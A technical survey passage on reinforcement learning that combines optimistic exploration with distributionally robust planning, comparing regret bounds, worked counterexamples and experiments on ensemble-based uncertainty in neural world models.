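For each state and action, let C(s, a) be the L1 confidence set for the training environment. Around every candidate p in C(s, a), the planner places an ambiguity set for deployment, with total variation radius ρ (an L1 radius of 2ρ). Most work on this problem uses episodes of H steps without discounting, so the combined update is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + max over p in C(s, a) of [ min over q with ‖q − p‖₁ ≤ 2ρ of Σ q(s′) V(s′) ]

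Take the earlier example, with next states worth 10, 5 and 0 and estimated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the confidence set has an L1 radius of 0.2 and ρ is 0.2. The optimistic step moves 0.1 from the worst state to the best, giving 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Nature then moves 0.2 from the best state to the worst, giving 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and an expected next value of 5.5. With unlimited data and the same estimated probabilities, the optimistic step would disappear and the value would be 4.5.

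Suppose another action has a known worst-case value of 4. The agent with nested sets chooses the uncertain action and keeps learning about it, which is correct because that action's true worst-case value is 4.5. A planner that was pessimistic about both sampling error and model error would value the uncertain action at 3.5 and never try it. If the known action were worth 5 instead, the agent with nested sets would try the uncertain one until the confidence radius fell below 0.1, after about 960 observations, and then switch. Adding a fixed allowance for model error to an optimistic set made the agent explore forever. With nested sets, the allowance lowers the action's value, and only sampling error encourages exploration.

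In practice, algorithms replace the outer maximum with a bonus, as MBIE-EB does. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, propose OPROVI-TV, which computes the worst case around the observed proportions and adds a bonus based on the observed variance. They judge it by robust regret over K episodes:

Σ [ best robust value − robust value of the policy used in episode k ]

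A policy's robust value is its worst-case value over the ambiguity set around the true training model. Robust regret therefore measures how each policy would perform in the worst deployment, although the agent runs these policies only in training.

If the confidence sets contain the true training model, the nested values are at least as high as the best robust values, by the same induction as for MBIE. The next step of the usual proof is harder because it relies on the agent's own visits to correct overestimates. Here, an overestimate matters in any state the agent would reach under the worst deployment, but the agent collects data only in states it reaches during training.

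### States that training never visits

Lu and colleagues show with a two-state example that this gap can make learning impossible. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. Episodes last three steps and start in the good state. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one of two actions returns the agent to the good state with probability p, and the other does so with a lower probability q. The agent isn't told which action is which.

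Training never takes the agent to the bad state, so it can't learn which action is right there. In deployment, a change in the transitions can send it there with probability ρ. If ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, preparing the wrong action lowers the robust value by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Whatever the agent does, it loses at least 0.04 per episode on average in one of the two versions of the environment, or 400 over 10,000 episodes. For longer episodes, Lu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ρHK, which grows linearly with the number of episodes K.

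An exploration bonus can't help, since no action in training leads to the bad state. Giving the training environment a tiny chance of reaching that state hardly helps. If the chance is 2^(−H) per episode and H = 20, the agent needs about a million episodes to see the state once. A simulator that could start in any state would solve the problem easily.

The difficulty arises because L1 and total variation sets include transition models that give probability to outcomes never seen in the data, a property that is otherwise useful. Dong and colleagues claimed in 2022 that an algorithm could achieve regret of order √K with such sets, but Lu and colleagues found an error in the proof, as did He, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*.

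### Assumptions that make training informative enough

One remedy is to assume that the environment has a failure state, which gives no reward and which the agent can't leave. With a total variation set, the worst-case model moves probability only to that state, where the agent has nothing to learn because its actions make no difference. All other states are at most as likely in the worst deployment as in training. Lu and colleagues assume only that some state has a robust value of zero, which is a weaker condition.

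Under this condition, the regret of OPROVI-TV is at most of order

√(min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SAK)

apart from logarithms and terms that matter less as K grows. With ρ = 0 this is the best possible order for ordinary learning. For larger radii, it corresponds to the same number of samples as Shi and colleagues' lower bound for learning with a simulator, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). A larger radius therefore makes learning easier here too.

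The condition fits some problems well, such as the warehouse to which Lu and colleagues apply it, where too large a backlog of orders triggers an emergency that ends normal operation. But it effectively assumes that the worst outcome is final. In the two-state example, the agent could have recovered from the bad state if it had learned how. Adding an artificial failure state to such an environment would change the problem, because nature could then send the agent there.

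He and colleagues instead limit how much more often the worst deployment visits a state than training does. Their supremal visitation ratio, C, is the largest value of

(probability of visiting a state in the worst deployment) / (probability of visiting it in training)

over all policies, steps and states. In the two-state example it is infinite.

A rough calculation shows how C affects regret. If training visits a state with probability d per episode, it yields about dK observations there, so the error is of order 1/√(dK). If the worst deployment visits the state with probability w, the error adds about w/√(dK) to regret per episode, or √(w/d) · √(wK) over K episodes. This is at most √(CK). He and colleagues prove that in some environments every algorithm has regret of this order, and that the bounds for their algorithm, ORBIT, match it in C and K but have extra factors of S, A and H. The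 radius also affects the bound through C, since a larger ambiguity set can include models that visit rare states more often.

### Chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets

Chi-squared and KL sets don't allow outcomes with probability zero in training, so the two-state example doesn't apply to them. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) conclude that rarely visited states cause no difficulty for these sets. They propose ORVIT, also called RVI-f, and state a regret bound for chi-squared sets that requires neither a failure state nor a bounded visitation ratio.

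The table gives the main terms without constants and logarithms. Here ρ is the radius in whichever distance defines the set, and p is the smallest positive transition probability in training.

| Algorithm and set | Assumption | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPROVI-TV, total variation | A state with robust value zero | √(min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SAK) | Same order at ρ = 0 |
| ORBIT, total variation | Bounded C | √(C · H⁴S³AK) | √(CK) |
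| ORBIT, chi-squared | Bounded C | (1 + √ρ) · √(C · H⁴S³AK) | √(CK) |
| ORBIT, KL | Bounded C, p above zero | (1 + H√S/(ρp)) · √(C · H²SAK) | √(CK) |
| ORVIT, chi-squared | None stated | √((1 + ρ) · H⁴SAK) | Same order |
| ORVIT, KL | p above zero | e^(H²) · √(H⁴SAK/(pρ²)) | √(H⁴SAK/((1 − p)ρ²)) |

The chi-squared bound for ORVIT can't hold in general. A corridor of 100 steps gives a counterexample. In training, a fair coin at each step decides whether the agent moves on or goes to a safe state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends. At the far end, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the problem has two versions that differ in which action is rewarded. A chi-squared radius of 1 allows a probability of 0.5 to become 1, so in the worst case at deployment the agent always reaches the far end. In training it gets there with probability 2^(−100)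 per episode. After 10²⁰ episodes the agent will almost certainly never have been there, and its expected regret will be about 5 × 10¹⁹ in one of the two versions. The stated bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, is about 2 × 10¹⁵.

He and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally, proving that for all three kinds of set there are environments with C = 2^(2A) in which every algorithm has regret of order at least 2^A√K. The radius matters a great deal, though. At a chi-squared radius of 0.01, nature could raise the probability at each step of the corridor only to 0.55, and the agent would hardly ever reach the far end in deployment either.

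The corridor also shows that some exponential dependence on H is unavoidable for KL sets with a radius of ln 2 (about 0.69), since that radius also allows a change from 0.5 to 1. ORVIT's KL bound contains a far larger exponential factor than the corridor requires: e^(H²), which is about 70 billion for five-step episodes. Ghosh and colleagues' lower bound has no matching factor. The dependence on p is also unsettled, because the lower bound in their theorem has 1 − p where their comparison table has p.

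### What the experiments tested

He and colleagues varied C in a small environment with six states and ten actions. As C rose, the policy ORBIT learned after a fixed number of episodes fell further short of the best robust policy, as the theory predicts. In another simulated environment, all their robust policies did better than a non-robust one once the change between training and testing exceeded 0.6 on their scale. On Frozen Lake, a grid world where the agent must cross slippery ice while avoiding holes, the robust policies did better in most tested conditions.

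Ghosh and colleagues compared ORVIT with ORBIT and UCBVI on Frozen Lake and on a gambling problem, with episodes of 40 and 80 steps. ORVIT had the lowest robust regret throughout. The comparison with ORBIT is more informative because UCBVI doesn't try to minimise robust regret. These results support ORVIT as a practical method, but unlike the corridor, neither task was designed to hide an important state.

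*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) combines optimism and robustness in a tree search. The planner simulates trajectories from the current state and chooses actions with an exploration bonus. When it passes values back up the tree, it uses the worst case over an ambiguity set around the simulated frequencies. After n simulated trajectories, the average error in the value of the current state is of order 1/√n, as in ordinary tree search. Dam and colleagues couldn't determine how the constant depends on the number of states and actions or on the search depth, so the result doesn't rule out exponential dependence.

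In the Frozen Lake test, the planner used an assumed slip probability of 0.3. The table gives the success rates for two actual slip probabilities.

| Planner | Actual slip probability 0.1 | Actual slip probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 15% | 10% |
| Total variation set | 18% | 12% |
| Chi-squared set | 55% | 35% |
| Wasserstein set | 58% | 32% |

A Wasserstein set limits how far probability moves as well as how much. All the sets had a radius of 0.5, but the same radius allows different changes under each distance. In total variation, it lets nature redirect half of all transitions to the worst state, so a smaller total variation radius might have done better. The chi-squared and Wasserstein planners also had a large advantage when the assumed slip probability was correct, which protection against a wrong model can't explain.

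### Several agents

With several learning agents, the aim is an equilibrium in which no agent can improve its worst-case value by changing its policy alone. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the nested approach to this problem. Its algorithm, MORNAVI, computes optimistic robust values for each agent and then solves for an equilibrium at every state.

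For total variation sets, MORNAVI needs failure states and has the same regret bound as OPROVI-TV, with A replaced by the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 for five agents with four actions each. MORNAVI's KL bound contains the same e^(H²) as ORVIT's. Farhat and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret that grows as the square root of the product of K and the number of joint actions, even when nature can't reach states absent from training. They also prove that regret can grow linearly with K when nature can reach such states.

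MORNAVI chooses every agent's policy. Lu and colleagues instead study the case where the learner controls one player and faces an opponent who adapts between episodes. The learner's regret is measured against the reward it could guarantee under the worst combination of opponent and transitions. If the learner observes the opponent's actions and a condition like the one for OPROVI-TV holds, this regret is at most of order min{H, 1/ρ} · HS√(ABK), where A and B are the two players' numbers of actions.

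### When nature already acts during learning

In all these methods, the training environment is fixed and nature intervenes only at deployment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that learns in the environment where it has to perform, with nature acting from the start. In one example, a household robot can use fixed probabilities to describe the motion of objects fairly well, but it can describe people's behaviour only by a set of probability distributions, and people may react to what it did earlier.

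Each of the agent's hypotheses assigns every action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. Nature can choose any distribution from the true hypothesis's set in each round and can take the whole history into account. The agent has to learn which hypothesis is true, so it doesn't receive a centre and a radius in advance. Its regret after T rounds is

T × (largest reward that any action guarantees under the true hypothesis) − (expected reward collected)

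with nature choosing the behaviour that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose a commuter has two routes. Under the true hypothesis, the first gets them to work on time with probability at least 0.7, whatever other drivers do, and the second with probability at least 0.4. The benchmark is therefore 0.7 per day. If traffic happens to make the second route punctual 90% of the time, the commuter can have low regret without discovering this. Comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight would be more demanding, and Appel and Kosoy cite a result that regret against that policy can be exponential in the length of an episode. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) also describes competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis as the easier aim.

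With this notion of regret, unvisited states are no longer an obstacle. In the two-state example, if nature never sends the agent to the bad state, the agent collects the full reward and has no regret for not knowing what to do there. If nature does send it there, the agent can learn from the visit. Robust regret, by contrast, counts the loss the agent would suffer in the bad state even if it has never been there.

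An agent that learns a set of distributions can predict too high a reward without contradicting a hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis that guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 allows a prediction of 0.9 even when the environment gives 0.8. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a betting market in which each hypothesis gains wealth when the market's predictions conflict with it. The market also includes a pessimistic bettor that gains wealth when the predicted rewards are too high. The agent then chooses actions that either yield high rewards or help distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

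For robust MDPs with T episodes and total rewards scaled to about 1, Appel and Kosoy's regret bound is of order H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Adjusting for the different reward scale and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes smaller than the earlier one at about S⁷A episodes. With S = 5 states and A = 2 actions, that is about 156,000 episodes. Appel and Kosoy don't have an efficient algorithm that achieves their bound, and whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T is an open question.

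### Separate stages and real conflicts

It makes most sense to treat exploration and robustness as separate stages when mistakes in training do little harm and training can reach every state that matters. An agent with a resettable simulator can collect data everywhere and then plan robustly, without optimism. When a failure state exists, OPROVI-TV's regret bound is no larger than the bound for ordinary learning, even without resets. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) gives a regret bound with separate terms for exploration and for estimating the worst case. In the two-state example, learning fails because the agent lacks data, and planning less pessimistically for deployment would not supply them.

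The exploration stage still has to take the later ambiguity set into account. Ordinary exploration can miss a state that good policies almost never visit in training, but a robust planner may need data on how to recover from it. Where possible, designers can start some training episodes in states that a worst-case model would lead to.

Exploration and robustness conflict when the agent has to learn in a setting where mistakes can do serious harm. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) argues that an online agent can't explore arbitrarily and has to control the risk of worst-case outcomes while it learns. Bounding the robust regret helps to some extent. The training environment belongs to the ambiguity set, so each policy's expected reward in training is at least its robust value. Total expected training reward over K episodes is therefore at least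 K times the best robust value, minus the regret. This limits the total loss but not the loss in any one episode, so early episodes can still go badly.

An agent may lose little by exploring. In the earlier example of a robust learner that stops learning, the eleven missing trials would have meant about 1.4 fewer successes on average, even at the lowest success rate in the new action's set. But that calculation assumes the agent can return to the familiar action after a failure. If a failed trial could kill a patient or destroy the robot, the agent can't make up the loss later, so it needs evidence from another source before trying the action.

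## Do these methods carry over to neural world models?

So far, the agent has kept a table of counts. A robot that sees through a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so its table would have no useful counts for most situations. It can instead learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Most world models compress each observation into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how those numbers change. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this compression can lose information about hazards.

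Optimistic and robust planning both have neural versions. Most of them replace the L1 set with the disagreement among several networks, but no theorem guarantees that this disagreement covers the networks' true error.

### Why a literal L1 set fails

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained world models on 64 by 64 pixel images with 32 levels per colour channel, which allows 2^61,440 different images. Weissman's radius scales as √(S/n), so no realistic amount of data could bring it below 2, the largest possible L1 distance.

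Using physical coordinates hardly helps. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) studied a simulated robot whose state consists of six numbers for its position, direction and velocities. If each number could take 100 values, there would be 10¹² states, and a radius of 0.2 would require about 3.5 × 10¹³ observations of every action in every state. Wang's training data had about 57,000 transitions. Nearly every state-action pair would have at most one observation, and with one observation the 95% radius exceeds 2 even if there are only three possible next states. The set then contains every distribution. An optimistic planner would therefore assume the best possible future after every action and a robust planner the worst, so both would choose actions by immediate reward alone.

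L1 distance also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a model predicts with certainty that a block will stop at 1.00 m and it stops at 1.01 m, the L1 distance is 2, the same as for an error of a metre. Random noise reduces the distance for small errors. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 cm, an error of 1 cm in the predicted average gives an L1 distance of 0.77, and an error of 1 mm gives 0.08.

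### Ensembles in place of sets

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points, often on different samples of the data. Their average prediction is μ(s, a), and their disagreement, σ(s, a), is the spread of their predictions. The predictions tend to differ more where the networks have less data, so σ serves the same purpose as 1/√n in a tabular model.

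H-UCRL, which Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause proposed in 2020, is the closest neural counterpart of UCRL2. Its planner assumes that the next state is

s′ = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η + noise

where β sets the size of the allowance. The planner chooses η, a list of numbers between −1 and 1, along with the action. Suppose the ensemble predicts that a car will stop at 1.0 m, with σ = 0.1 m and β = 2. The car could then stop anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 m. If the parking space is at 1.1 m, the planner sets η to 0.5 and assumes that the car will stop exactly there. A robust planner would choose the most harmful stopping point in the same range.

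Choosing η adds one control for each number in the state. Wang's robot would need nine controls instead of three, and the main latent state in Berger and colleagues' experiments has 230 numbers. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) avoids these extra controls by planning with the average model and adding λ‖σ‖ to the reward, as MBIE-EB does with its bonus. In tests on a radio-controlled car, it learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 attempts and outperformed the previous leading method. Plan2Explore (Sekar and colleagues, 2020) uses the disagreement as the only reward, so it gathers data before anyone has specified a task.

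Pessimistic methods penalize uncertainty instead of rewarding it. MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from the reward. MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) ends an imagined trajectory in a penalty state as soon as the ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold. R-max does the opposite, giving unknown state-action pairs the largest possible value.

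RAMBO (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) trains the transition model adversarially. It alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the model to lower the policy's predicted value while still fitting the logged data. The model corresponds to nature, the adversary in a robust MDP. The implied ambiguity set isn't rectangular, because changing the model's weights to alter one prediction alters others too.

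RH-UCRL (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) trains an agent against an adversary that disturbs the system, for instance by pushing a robot. The agent chooses the policy that does best against the adversary under optimistic predictions, and the adversary then chooses the disturbance that does the most harm under pessimistic ones. Because the adversary acts during training, the agent collects data in the states that the disturbances lead to. The nested methods of the previous section lacked such data in the two-state example. Designers can use this remedy only where they can apply the disturbances safely.

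| Method | Update | Counterpart in a set |
|---|---|---|
| H-UCRL | Maximise value over the policy and η | Best model in a box around the prediction |
| SOMBRL | Reward + λ‖σ‖, under the average model | Bonus in place of the best model |
| Plan2Explore | Disagreement as the only reward | Bonus without a task |
| MOPO | Reward − λ × uncertainty | Penalty in place of the worst model |
| MOReL | Penalty state where disagreement exceeds a threshold | Radius of 0 where the ensemble agrees, unlimited elsewhere |
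| RAMBO | Train the model to minimise λ × value − log-likelihood of the data | Worst model that still fits the data |
| RH-UCRL | Policy: maximise over π, minimise over the adversary, maximise over η. Adversary: minimise over its own policy and η | Best model for the agent, worst for the adversary's choice |

### Model exploitation

The pessimistic methods are meant to prevent model exploitation, in which a planner finds plans that do well in the model and badly in reality. Model exploitation has the same cause as the nominal planner's mistake in the earlier 51-action example. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for self-driving cars. Logs of competent driving contain few late-braking manoeuvres, so a world model trained on them predicts the results of late braking poorly, and the planner tends to choose the manoeuvres whose value the model overestimates.

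*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines two transition models as exploitable, for a given set of policies and given rewards, if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The mistaken river model meets this definition because swimming is worth 1.77 in the true river and 0.95 in the model, while staying is worth 1 in both. The definition therefore also covers cases where the model undervalues the better policy.

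The paper proves that exploitation in this sense is almost unavoidable. Suppose the set of policies contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. Then any two transition models are exploitable, unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof considers the direction in which a small change to a policy raises its value most. If this direction differs between the two models at some policy, then some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, so the models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree everywhere, the two models rank all policies identically. This last step holds because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement on a small region extends to all policies.

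The result still holds if we consider only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies. Considering only a finite list of policies doesn't always avoid it either. For reward functions, the corresponding problem is reward hacking, where an imperfect reward ranks two policies in the wrong order. Under mild conditions, any finite list of policies permits some imperfect reward that never misorders them, but the paper gives a counterexample to the equivalent claim for transition models.

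The theorem shows that a reversed pair of policies exists, but the difference in their values may be tiny, and the planner may never have to choose between them. If both models have the same best policy, a planner that finds it loses no value.

The paper therefore also defines exploitation with a margin ε, where each model must prefer its own favourite by more than ε. Adding the two preferences shows that the models' values for at least one of the policies must differ by more than ε. Exploitation by this margin is thus impossible if the simulation lemma limits every value error to ε. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the models at any state and action. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr's tight form of the lemma becomes

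value error ≤ δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for H gives the safe horizon:

H = [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

If the effective horizon is no longer than this, the model cannot rank a policy above one that is truly better by more than ε. The bound is tight, and √(ε/δ) is a simpler, more conservative approximation.

With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 1, the L1 error must be at most 0.025 at every state and action. For a table with 100 states, certifying this with Weissman's inequality takes about 237,000 observations of each state-action pair. A deterministic world model does even worse by this measure. If the real environment is also deterministic, an error of even a millimetre anywhere gives δ = 1 and a safe horizon of 1 + ε, which is two steps for a margin of 1. The theorem applies to finite MDPs, so using it here means dividing positions into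 very small cells.

### Disagreement as a measure of danger

Wang tested whether model uncertainty can keep a robot from colliding with obstacles. The robot has to reach a goal in a simulated arena of 10 by 10 metres, with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It observes its own velocities, the direction of the goal and distance readings from 32 lidar beams, but not the motion of the obstacles. At each step the planner samples 50 sequences of ten actions and takes the first action of the best one.

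Wang first compared four models trained on the same 200 episodes: a physics model with a learned correction, a fully learned network, a recurrent model with a latent state and an ensemble of three networks. The recurrent model's mean squared error was 0.72, about half the fully learned network's 1.47, but the robot's average reward was similar with both (−1.97 and −2.15). Wang then used two one-sided tests, with 200 episodes per model, to check whether the data ruled out a reward difference larger than 1 in either direction. By this standard, the three single models were equivalent, with p-values of 0.003, 0.018 and 0.042. With the ensemble, the robot's reward was −4.49 and it collided in 38% of episodes, so the results don't support the abstract's description of all four models as equivalent.

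Wang then kept the model and planner fixed and added different risk terms, weighted by λ, to the planner's cost. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. The last column gives the chance that the signal is higher in a randomly chosen collision state than in a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | Chance of correct ordering |
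|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | Not given |
| Smallest lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

Penalising uncertainty clearly didn't help, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker. If the episodes were independent samples, a rise from 26% to 34% would have a p-value of about 0.08. Wang reports p < 0.0001, but for a comparison between the uncertainty penalty and the collision predictor at λ = 5.

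Wang's explanation is that uncertainty and danger occur in different places. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was 0.108. Near moving obstacles it was −0.06, because the models could predict an obstacle's motion well once the robot had seen it. The penalty therefore steered the robot away from open areas where predictions were uncertain and towards obstacles whose positions it knew.

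This experiment doesn't test robust planning in the usual sense. A robust planner protects the value it maximises, so that value must include the cost of collisions if the planner is to avoid them. Apart from the risk term, Wang's planner minimises only the distance to the goal and the size of its actions, so even a perfect worst-case estimate of that cost would not include the harm of hitting an obstacle. The result is good evidence that uncertainty can't replace a measure of danger, but it doesn't show whether an uncertainty penalty would help a planner that already counts collisions as a cost. Wang limits the conclusion to settings with hidden variables and abrupt costs, and notes that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly when the agent observes the full state and the dynamics are smooth.

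### Whether disagreement tracks the model's own error

A penalty or bonus based on disagreement can work only if disagreement is higher where the model is more wrong. Berger and colleagues describe this as well established for models that predict physical coordinates directly, where earlier work used disagreement to limit exploitation, guide exploration and make agents more cautious. MOPO and MOReL were designed for such models.

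Berger and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement stops tracking model error over long predictions in the latent models used by Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from imagined trajectories. They trained ensembles of five predictors on four simulated control tasks and compared 50-step imagined trajectories with the results of the same actions in the simulator. In unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was appropriately high at first, but it quickly fell to the level for familiar states while the error in predicted body positions kept growing. The imagined trajectories were drifting back to latent states that were common in training, whether or not the simulated body would have gone there. The models also predicted too much reward, so a pessimistic planner would have removed its penalty when it was needed to offset the overestimate.

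*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested disagreement on a robot task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The model, DINO-WM, predicts changes in the features that a fixed image-recognition network extracts from each frame. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors and compared the disagreement among them with the error in the block's position, measured in the simulator. The rank correlation was 0.56 one step ahead, where 1 is a perfect ordering, and fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined trajectory. Disagreement kept growing over 50 steps, so the drift back to familiar states didn't recur, but it became a poor indicator of which predictions were worst.

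Disagreement was least useful when the environment changed. Khan and Šiljak altered the simulation partway through 200 trajectories and compared one-step predictions with those for the same trajectory without the change:

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | Not affected by design | × 1.13 |

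An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal trajectories went off in only 2% of those with a slippery floor.

The predictors could have detected the slippery floor from how the block slid between frames, but they barely used its motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, the prediction error on the slippery floor hardly changed. Motion was of little use for prediction during training, because friction never varied and the block normally moved only while the pusher touched it.

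This is the neural form of an L1 set that shrinks around a biased simulator. The networks learned from the same data and share its omissions, so their disagreement can at best reflect sampling error. More networks of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of their spread but wouldn't reveal a mistake that they all make. However, the three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released DINO-WM model, and the study covers a single task. Khan and Šiljak confirmed that the released model also ignores the block's motion, but they don't claim that methods such as MOPO and MOReL fail on the physical coordinates they were designed for.

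*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) also found that disagreement is informative mainly near the training data. For five predictors built on fixed image features, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for actions chosen by a trained policy and 0.027 for random actions, where the confidence interval included zero.

These correlations concern errors in the features, which may not be the errors that matter. Vakalis gave three models of a running robot the same actions as the simulator and compared the predicted changes over five steps with the real ones. The overall change in features was close to correct, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that represented the robot's speed pointed in almost the wrong direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Assuming no effect on speed would have been more accurate.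 For a tabular model, the duality bound converts an L1 error into a limit on the error in value. A distance between latent states gives no such limit unless we know something about how value depends on those states.

This may also explain why Wang found that a more accurate model didn't lead to better plans. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a model trained to predict rewards and values, and measured how well each predicted the effects of actions on task-relevant quantities. The rank correlation between the error in these predictions and the reward the agent earned was −0.90. The error in predicted rewards was small for all five sizes. These results cover only five related models on one task, so they are at most suggestive evidence that what a model predicts accurately can matter more than its average accuracy.

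### A case without extra exploitation

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for model exploitation and found no sign that a more powerful planner made it worse. In the task, a simulated robot has to reach goals without entering hazards, using a world model learned from logs. Younger compared planners that sample many action sequences with one that improves a sampled plan by following the model's gradients, which could lead it straight to the model's errors.

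For each plan, Younger compared the predicted return with the return the robot received. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 at a planning horizon of ten steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 at thirty. The gradient-based planner that started from a sampled plan overestimated returns by about as much as the samplers did at every horizon. Younger attributes the general overestimate to the value function's training, which favours the better outcomes in the data.

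The planners used no uncertainty penalty, but the method was still cautious because the value function never learned from actions outside the log, which removes one source of exaggerated values. The robot also has only two controls, so sampling can search the possible actions thoroughly and may find the same model errors as gradients do. The study therefore shows that stronger optimisation needn't increase exploitation of those errors on a small problem, but not that a planner can do without pessimism on a larger one.

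As in Wang's experiment, a signal trained on measured danger worked well. Younger uses a model that predicts the distance to the nearest hazard, and accepts only plans that keep clear of it. The robot entered a hazard within ten steps after about 0.04% of the plans that met this requirement and 3% of those that didn't. At least a fifth of episodes still ended in a hazard, mostly after the planner found no acceptable plan and the robot carried on anyway. Qu and colleagues also train a collision predictor on simulated crashes, because logs of good driving contain too few crashes. These signals need examples or measurements of each danger, so they don't protect against harms that nobody thought to record.

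### What guarantee survives

The argument for a lower bound on value carries over to neural networks if u(s, a) is at least the model's true L1 error at every state and action. Subtracting γ · u · span/2 from each reward then gives a lower bound on the value of every policy, by the same reasoning as for Petrik and Russell's theorem. For a tabular model, Weissman's inequality gives such a u from the visit counts with 95% confidence, whatever the true probabilities are. An ensemble of networks also gives an estimate of u, but no comparable guarantee that the estimate is large enough.

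Sukhija and colleagues prove a guarantee for optimism under stronger assumptions. Their model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every input. The noise is Gaussian, and the true dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions with a known limit on their complexity. With a suitable bonus, the regret over N episodes is then at most of order

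Γ^(3/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much N episodes could reveal about the dynamics. The number of states doesn't appear, since smoothness lets the agent generalise from one state to its neighbours. The number of dimensions still matters. For a common choice of smooth functions, Γ grows as (log N)^(d+1), where d counts the state variables and controls together. Wang's robot has d = 9. Ignoring constants, the bound then stays above N, the order of the largest possible regret, until about 10⁶⁵ episodes. The theorem shows that optimism can work without counts, but it gives no useful figure for a robot.

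Sukhija and colleagues say that the guarantee extends to neural networks if their uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie within a known multiple of σ everywhere with high probability. The slippery floor violates this condition. Checking calibration on held-out data from the same source wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the floor was never slippery in that data.

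Running the finished policy in the real environment gives a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 185 independent runs are enough to estimate the policy's average return to within a tenth of the range of possible returns, with 95% confidence. If 300 independent runs produce no collisions, the collision rate is below 1% with the same confidence. These guarantees apply only to the tested policy under the test conditions, and the runs themselves carry risk.

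### An experiment that would decide the question

Existing studies leave two possible explanations for why ensemble disagreement fails. The networks may lack the information needed to detect a change, or their disagreement may not signal one even with that information. Khan and Šiljak propose separating these explanations by giving the networks the object's motion, or enough recent history to infer the friction. As a control, they suggest making the ensemble more diverse without giving it this information. They also propose repeating the test on a second world model.

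A decisive experiment would train ensembles with and without motion information, on data with one level of friction and on data with several, and test them at friction levels absent from training. The test should use plans that a planner found by searching the model, since errors would be concentrated in those plans if the planner exploits the model. Running each plan in a simulator would give the true error in physical units. The researchers could then check whether, among plans of the same length, those with more ensemble disagreement have larger errors, and how often the true outcome lies within the range the planner assumed.

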